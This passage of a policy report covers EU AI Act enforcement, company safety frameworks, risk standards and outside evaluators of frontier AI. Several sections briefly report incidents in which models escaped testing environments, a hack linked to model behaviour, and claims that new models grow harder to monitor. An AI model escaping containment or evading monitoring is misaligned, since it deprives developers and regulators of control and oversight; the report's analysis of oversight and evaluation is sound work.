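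xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly damage innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. It has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The most detailed and expensive chapter was thus the one that xAI was willing to accept.

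Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the same month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He had a point about it going beyond the Act, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do any of it.

Soon after the refusal, Campos expected Meta to look for convenient readings of the law, such as putting a notice beside the download button telling people not to use a model in the EU. He thought the AI Office would reject this, and that a fine of 3 or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue might follow in 12 to 18 months. Sixteen months later, the Commission has not announced a fine.

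Papadatos expected the legal benefits of signing to bring most companies in, as they had with an earlier EU code on disinformation. But companies can leave a voluntary code, as Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023. A company that left the AI Code would still be bound by the Act, which makes leaving less attractive but does not rule it out.

### Enforcement since August 2026

When the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the unit that uses them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They had also wanted a whistleblower channel, and the AI Office opened one, along with a complaint tool for the public.

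The Commission used the powers for the first time in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that leading developers had to answer questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, without naming them. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler, the lawyer who had found supervision cooperative until then. The requests convinced Mätzler that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready, and either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the AI Office now uses the Code to assess even companies that did not sign it.

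After the July incidents, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. According to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published, or if it notified officials but not members of parliament.

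On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for these companies to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

Formal questions about the incidents followed in October, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. The AI Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the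 companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had not announced any fine or any order to change or withdraw a model. Its procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October. Under that draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and several kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

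Four months without a penalty is not slow by the standards of EU law, and a court might overturn a fine imposed before the rules on fining were final. But the pace seems slow compared with how fast the technology moves. The AI Office took until October to ask formal questions about a cyberattack disclosed in July, although the Code gives a company only five days to report a cyberattack by its model.

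### The research exemption

The two incidents may also fall outside the law. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

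Papadatos pointed to part of this problem when the Code came out. The Act does not regulate models that a company uses only for its own research, because they never reach the EU market, yet these models may be the most likely to escape their developer's control.

The Code goes further, with signatories promising to assess risks and report incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope. If officials or judges read the exemption broadly, the Code's promises about testing would be no more enforceable than those in a company's own framework.

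The Commission's position would be stronger if a model was already on the market when it misbehaved in a test, because the exemption for work done before a model goes on the market would be harder to apply. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

### Self-declared safety

In November three AI policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as those about computing power and test results. According to Uuk, they also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with every further step the Act allows, from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

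The chapter's text largely supports them. Northmoor defines the risk tiers, sets the safety margin, runs most of the tests, draws the samples and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The outside evaluators are the main independent check before release, and Northmoor chooses them. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but it would need staff as good as Northmoor's at drawing out what the model can do.

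Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX had the same weakness. The Code is better in one respect, because Northmoor has to send its reasoning to the AI Office in a single document, whereas the FAA learned about MCAS in fragments.

Papadatos defends leaving the thresholds to companies for now. Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures because they know how to estimate how often they happen. Nobody knows how to do this for most AI risks, so a limit set by officials today would be a guess. That is a fair reason to leave the number out of the Code, but it doesn't justify the AI Office accepting whatever number a company picks.

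Papadatos also doubts that the fines will deter frontier developers. Many of them spend far more than they earn, so a fine of 3 per cent of revenue could be a small part of their budgets. The power to keep a model off the market probably worries them more.

### How interpretation adds detail

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, on who inside a company answers for risk, shows what happens to a short passage once lawyers work on it. It requires a company to allocate four responsibilities:

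- overseeing how the company manages risk,
- "owning" the risks, which means managing them day to day,
- supporting and monitoring that work,
- giving the board independent assurance that it is adequate.

The Code describes one way to divide responsibility for risk that the AI Office will presume to be enough. A board committee oversees risk, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run research or products. Internal auditors provide assurance. If Northmoor's head of research also ran its safety monitoring, Northmoor would lose this presumption and have to show that its own arrangement worked as well.

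That still leaves much open, such as how much staff and money count as "appropriate". In October 2026 the European Commission published a study of how to interpret the commitment. It uses the methods EU lawyers usually apply, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, and also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The study provides a set of priorities for all three measures in the commitment and a detailed checklist for the one on allocating responsibilities.

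Two of the legal principles in the study favour different readings of the Code. Proportionality means that a duty should not burden a company more than its aim requires, which favours a lighter reading. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect, which favours a stricter one. Officials will therefore find an accepted legal argument for either easing or tightening the Code.

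The Orange Book's evaluators also added requirements by interpretation, and manufacturers could not safely finish a design while they waited for rulings. The study, by contrast, offers recommendations that companies can read in advance, and it concerns how a company is organised, so companies need not delay a model for it. If the AI Office published similar studies on testing time or safety margins, companies would find it harder to claim they had not known what "appropriate" meant. So far, the added detail covers the commitment that is easiest to turn into a checklist.

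### A global standard or a text read down

Campos presented the Code in August 2025 as a step towards a global standard, and its chairs hoped it would be a starting point for one. Campos's argument rests largely on the phrase "state of the art", which occurs throughout the chapter. If researchers develop a better way to test for a danger, the AI Office could expect companies to adopt it within perhaps 8 to 12 months, with no change to the text. Before the Code, researchers had to persuade each company separately, and they usually failed if the method cost anything. Company representatives told Campos that they gave the Code a much higher priority than voluntary promises such as the Seoul commitments.

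AI Frontiers also expects the Code's influence to reach beyond Europe, and CSET thought the chapter might indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide. Prović is more cautious and sees the Code as giving legal weight to existing norms more than exporting new ones, since the drafters built on principles that governments and companies had already accepted at international summits. Whether the Code becomes a template or stays a regional experiment depends on enforcement.

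Legislators outside the EU have borrowed little from the Code so far. All three American state laws came after it, and none includes its rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks or its requirement for outside testing. The laws and the Code both use company frameworks, but these are older than either. The Code may instead have influence through the companies, which have no obvious reason to test a model thoroughly for Europe and then sell a less tested one in America. Outsiders cannot measure this influence because the model reports are confidential.

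The Code's wording also supports the forecast that officials will interpret it narrowly. Nearly all the firm numbers concern paperwork, such as two days for an incident report, six months for an update and five samples per test. The provisions that determine how safe a model is use words like "appropriate" and "adequate". Under the glossary, a measure can count as appropriate if it follows best practice, defined as what developers themselves accept as best. Some provisions require the state of the art, which lets the AI Office ask for more than companies already do. But where the Code requires only appropriate measures, common practice among developers could become the legal standard.

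Campos, the more optimistic forecaster, accepts part of this. He expects the Code to improve the best companies more than the worst, which he thinks will do as little as they can get away with, and he doubts that the EU alone can make them behave. The Code would then serve as a guide for companies that already care about safety. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, attracted dirtier firms and had no measurable effect on pollution, but no regulator could fine its members for ignoring it.

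The record since August is evidence against the simple form of the more pessimistic forecast, that the AI Office would accept ordinary industry practice. The Office did not settle for what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, and asked further questions about outside evaluation as well as security. But its most pointed questions concern incidents that the press had already reported. There is no public sign that it has told any company that its safety margin was too small or that its testers had too little time, and a lenient reading of the Code would go unnoticed in those decisions.

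Formal proceedings would make some of this public. To find against OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission would have to say what counts as an adequate risk assessment, and every other developer could read its answer. If it decided instead that the research exemption covers tests like theirs, developers would have no enforceable obligations to the EU during the period when a new model is least understood.

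## Company safety frameworks since 2023

Companies were using risk tiers before the EU Code's drafters included them in its safety chapter. Anthropic published a framework based on such tiers in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed with their own. Legislators in Europe and America then built on these frameworks. Over the same period, several companies weakened the most demanding promises in their frameworks, partly because competitors might not make similar ones.

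### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces company safety frameworks to METR's own 2023 proposal. Anthropic was the first to adopt one, which it called its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving people with a basic science education serious help in making a biological weapon. It tests new models for that ability and promises stricter safeguards for any model that has it. Under the original policy, Anthropic would delay training or release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

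Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). It described ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for more dangerous ones, in some detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would need. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 for the first time, with new safeguards that included tighter security and classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for weapons-related content.

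Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected the policy to make its own staff finish safeguards before a launch, lead rivals to copy it, and give governments a reason to act each time a model crossed a threshold. Staff did build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

Governments were harder to persuade, partly because the test results were rarely clear. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

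At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies chose the levels themselves, and no government could penalise them for breaking their promises. Mistral and Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu AI, were among the sixteen. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

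### How Anthropic's policy changed

The table is based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Effective computing means the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tests every three months, with a warning margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing |
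| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months of other improvements; no fixed margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons development and AI research; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral pause; regular public risk reports |
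| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; trustees can request outside reviews |

Some of these changes corrected rules that had worked badly. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public history of the policy that it had finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It had also not designed the tests in one area to give the required margin, because nobody could predict the margin with confidence. The three-month schedule had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

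The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders in the same month that it first had to meet ASL-3. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but two months later the EU chapter listed insiders among the attackers that a company's security goal must cover.

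### Dropping the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a complete rewrite. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do and, in a separate column, those it thinks the whole industry needs. One row covers models that could stand in for the few experts able to develop new biological weapons. For these, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends that the industry adopt security that can stop even well-resourced attackers, roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, but does not promise to reach that level alone.

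Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. In the most likely situation, where several companies are racing and some are careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

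The threshold for automated research is high. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, companies use three times as much computing and methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain.

Version 3.4 clarified that the pace must also double from its fastest earlier period. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would then account for half of the progress, since nine is three times three. But the pace would not have doubled, so the threshold would not be crossed unless the models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a comparable cost.

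In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that gives its reasons for going ahead. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to ask for a review.

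**Anthropic's reasons.** Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If it stopped training models while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards. RAND judges that its security level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

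The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, think this was a real problem. They think openly dropping the promise to pause was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using an exception to go ahead anyway.

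Many people had taken the commitment to pause as a firm promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic broke its word by removing it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might relax key promises if other developers did not make similar ones, but he admits that readers could easily get a different impression.

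The history of that exception supports both sides. Williams and Freund found that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore dropped its firm commitment to pause by October 2024, sixteen months before most critics noticed.

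Even so, dropping the promise to pause makes a dangerous release more likely. Williams and Freund point out that breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A company that admits a high risk in a report and then justifies the release will attract less attention.

The competitor argument also has a flaw that one company cannot fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies sell similar models that together raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 to 6 per cent. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the chance would only fall to 5.8 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only 0.2 percentage points, so all five keep selling. Anthropic does require its board and trustees to approve a release that depends heavily on this reasoning,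 and it must publish the comparison with competitors.

The argument is strongest for safeguards that cost a lot and do little unless everyone adopts them. It does not explain why Anthropic could not promise more of the safeguards it can afford. The company found that it could meet ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals or to board approval for the most capable models.

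They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), which wrote the first framework, proposed a formal code to do what its framework cannot. Frontier developers would have to test for a set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company had used such positions before to stand out from rivals.

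### One policy for the company and another for the law

Anthropic has had two safety documents since December 2025. That month it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be.

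OpenAI made the same split on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the company must have under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

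The legal documents cover more dangers than the voluntary policies. Anthropic's legal document includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons. Its rewritten voluntary policy dropped nuclear and radiological risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which had never been a full category in that policy.

OpenAI's legal document is also firmer about release than Anthropic's voluntary policy. If a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy it until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The legal document has no exception for competitors' actions, while the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to rivals.

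OpenAI gives no figure for its safety margins and has not yet defined the tiers for harmful manipulation that the EU Code requires. It prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring how people use a model after release. It says it "may" ask outside experts for input, although the Code normally requires independent evaluators. The full version of the framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office could be stricter than the public summary.

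Fines make it more important which document contains a company's promise. Northmoor, the invented company, promised outside testers ten days and gave them four. If the ten days were only in its voluntary policy and its legal document said "adequate time", breaking the promise would carry no penalty. To impose a fine, California would have to argue that four days were inadequate. Anthropic followed this pattern in February 2026 when it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary document, two months after naming a different document as its framework under SB 53.

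Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary has some advantages. If every sentence in it could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to cut the ambitious ones. The voluntary policy also gives the public more information in one respect. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain roughly what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to send to officials, and Anthropic publishes them with some redactions.

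### Scoring the frameworks

The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

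They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. If one company scored 80 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20 and 60, they would average 45 and 40, but the ceiling would be 70. The actual ceiling was 54 per cent.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
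| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap was widest for governance, where companies could borrow from other industries. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. No company reached 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like halting development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for companies' own learning than for holding them to account.

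The method measures what a company has written down, so a careless company with a long document might outscore a careful one with a short document. The study checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality. Most of the criteria follow a model framework by Campos, a co-author and the head of SaferAI, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's view of good practice.

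The figures matter for the EU Code because its glossary ties "appropriate" measures to best practice. If officials took best practice to mean what a typical company does, the standard would be the frameworks that scored 18 per cent. If they took it to mean the best method in use anywhere for each task, the standard would be closer to 54 per cent. The second reading fits the Code's definition better, since that definition refers to the best available methods.

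In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's measures with the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in three tables: *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The governance table, for instance, lists the Code's rule that a company must define who is responsible for risk at every level next to each company's own arrangements.

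The institute's July 2026 index extended the comparison to the three American state laws. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. They used the comparison as background and could weigh the indicators as they liked. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. None of these last four had published a framework.

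The reviewers' comments on governance show that company practice was still far from the Code. They found that OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisers, and that Google DeepMind had not made clear who could stop a release. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter but had no defined decision-maker and no advisory or audit body. Mistral had signed the whole Code. Either company may have given the AI Office unpublished documents, but the public ones did not show that signing had changed much.

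The index has its own biases. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both belong to a different part of the index, so they do not affect the framework grades.

According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this, because OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. Another reviewer, Stuart Russell, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. This overstates Anthropic's position, which allows such a release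 in some circumstances, though the company has not announced one.

Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. California's law was already in force but does not require a company to pause, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the duties behind the EU Code. Under the Code, signatories judge whether a model's own risks are acceptable, so companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have trouble defending a release in Europe by pointing to their rivals.

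The *International AI Safety Report* likewise found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had started to require some of it by law.

### Frameworks that combine both

Companies are also adopting the language of the laws. OpenAI's definitions of cyberattack and weapons risks follow the Code almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording with California's list of crimes that a model might commit by itself, and its measure of severe harm comes from California. OpenAI credits METR's original proposal as another influence.

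In the month the Commission published the Code, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared companies' practices with the Code's safety measures in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*.

METR's sample framework combines the Code and company policies into a template that a developer could fill in and use. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches one threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. It would also need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model.

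In November METR added material from California's SB 53 to its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A key now marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The last group includes industry best practices, which the Code expects signatories to exceed. The SB 53 passages cover, among other things, the reports the law requires on the risks of using a model inside the company.

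METR released the text into the public domain, so any developer can copy it. A new company that did so would start from a document that aims to satisfy both the EU and California, and would have less reason to write a lighter one. But copying can produce paperwork that nobody in the company uses, as happened with the documents that manufacturers wrote for Orange Book evaluators. METR warns that it does not consider the example state of the art, does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels, and would not recommend it if the law did not require such a document.

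## Testing frontier models: official standards and working practice

One threshold in METR's template concerns hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. To apply it, someone has to choose the tasks, decide how many attempts the model gets and check the results. Standards bodies have written general rules for managing AI risk, but none that settle these choices for frontier models. AI companies, government institutes and outside evaluators make the choices themselves and often revise them.

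### ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk standards

ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard covers how a company organises its work on AI and uses the same template as ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard. It requires an AI policy, a procedure for assessing risks, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. Outside auditors can certify companies that meet these requirements, as they did Anthropic in January 2025.

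Northmoor could hold this certificate whether its model N3 scored 75 or 95 per cent on the virology test, as long as it had a procedure for dealing with the score and followed it. The certificate might win Northmoor some customers, but they would learn little about N3 from it.

Older standards deal with risk itself. ISO 31000 offers guidance to organisations of any kind, ISO/IEC 23894 applies that guidance to AI, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises committees on handling safety in the standards they write. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo, compared these with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that each set lacked much of what the other contained.

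The frameworks seldom define risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO 14971, the medical device standard, defines it as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a late launch could count as a risk for Northmoor, but a stranger's death would count only if preventing it were one of Northmoor's objectives.

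The frameworks also usually go straight from a test score to safeguards, without estimating the risk. If N3 reaches 80 per cent in virology, a company following the standards would have to estimate how much more likely the model makes a successful attack, and how many people an attack might kill. The frameworks rarely explain how to combine the results of several tests, or whether the top tier for hacking is as dangerous as the top tier for biology. The general standards call for these estimates but don't explain how to make them for an AI model, so Northmoor would still need a method if it adopted one.

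In other respects the companies are ahead of the official standards. Their frameworks name specific dangers, and some use quick early tests to decide when a model needs thorough ones. Some test the model with the extra tools a real user would have, and some provide for outside testing, which the standards rarely mention. The general risk standards also do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents.

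The standards also become outdated quickly. ISO reviews each of its standards every five years, so the first review of ISO/IEC 42001 is due around the end of 2028. By comparison, Anthropic revised its framework eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two. Several of them work for bodies that promote standards, which may incline them toward that answer, and they could judge only what companies had published. Neither limitation affects their point about scores and risk, which applies equally to the thresholds that signatories of the EU Code set.

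### The late European standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects by the end of April 2025. The standards were to support the AI Act, which was still a draft. The first draft standard to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so six months after the deadline.

The standards are for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, before there were agreed methods for complying. The EU postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. That law also tightened the rules by banning AI that makes sexual images of people without their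 consent.

American officials kept the date for the OSI purchasing rule but let agencies exempt themselves one by one, whereas the EU postponed its date for everyone. The delay leaves people without the protection for longer, but it avoids teaching companies that they can ignore a rule in force.

None of the ten subjects covers the duties of frontier developers. The AI Act provides for a harmonised standard for their models to replace the Code of Practice, but there is no public sign that anyone has begun to draft it. The late standards will affect frontier models only indirectly. For instance, an employer's recruitment software that ran on N3 would have to meet them.

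### System cards and government testers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing its tests, the results and the safeguards. Competitors began to do the same, some under the name "model card". No law required this, and a company could publish late without penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, after critics had complained. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide a summary of their risk assessments, but they still choose most of the tests.

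Governments test models too, mostly by agreement with developers. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI depends on companies for access to their models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). In December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI still had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister's answer is consistent with a single refusal, but Anthropic's decision shows that companies can decline testing.

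In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The center is part of NIST, the agency that wrote the OSI purchasing rule. NIST's role is now almost the reverse of what it was then, because its staff examine existing models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and it has issued no binding specification.

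### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside has seen it, and that much of the danger depends on the company's own controls. Apollo proposed placing evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. It had an interest in that remedy, but the timing of the hack supports its argument.

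In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose members pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. METR's access had grown over the year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February report, had drawn on five passages missing from the public version and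 on answers to more than two dozen questions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The next table gives the terms for three of the arrangements. It draws on METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

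| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but only about released models |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
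| What the evaluator can disclose about cuts | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed.

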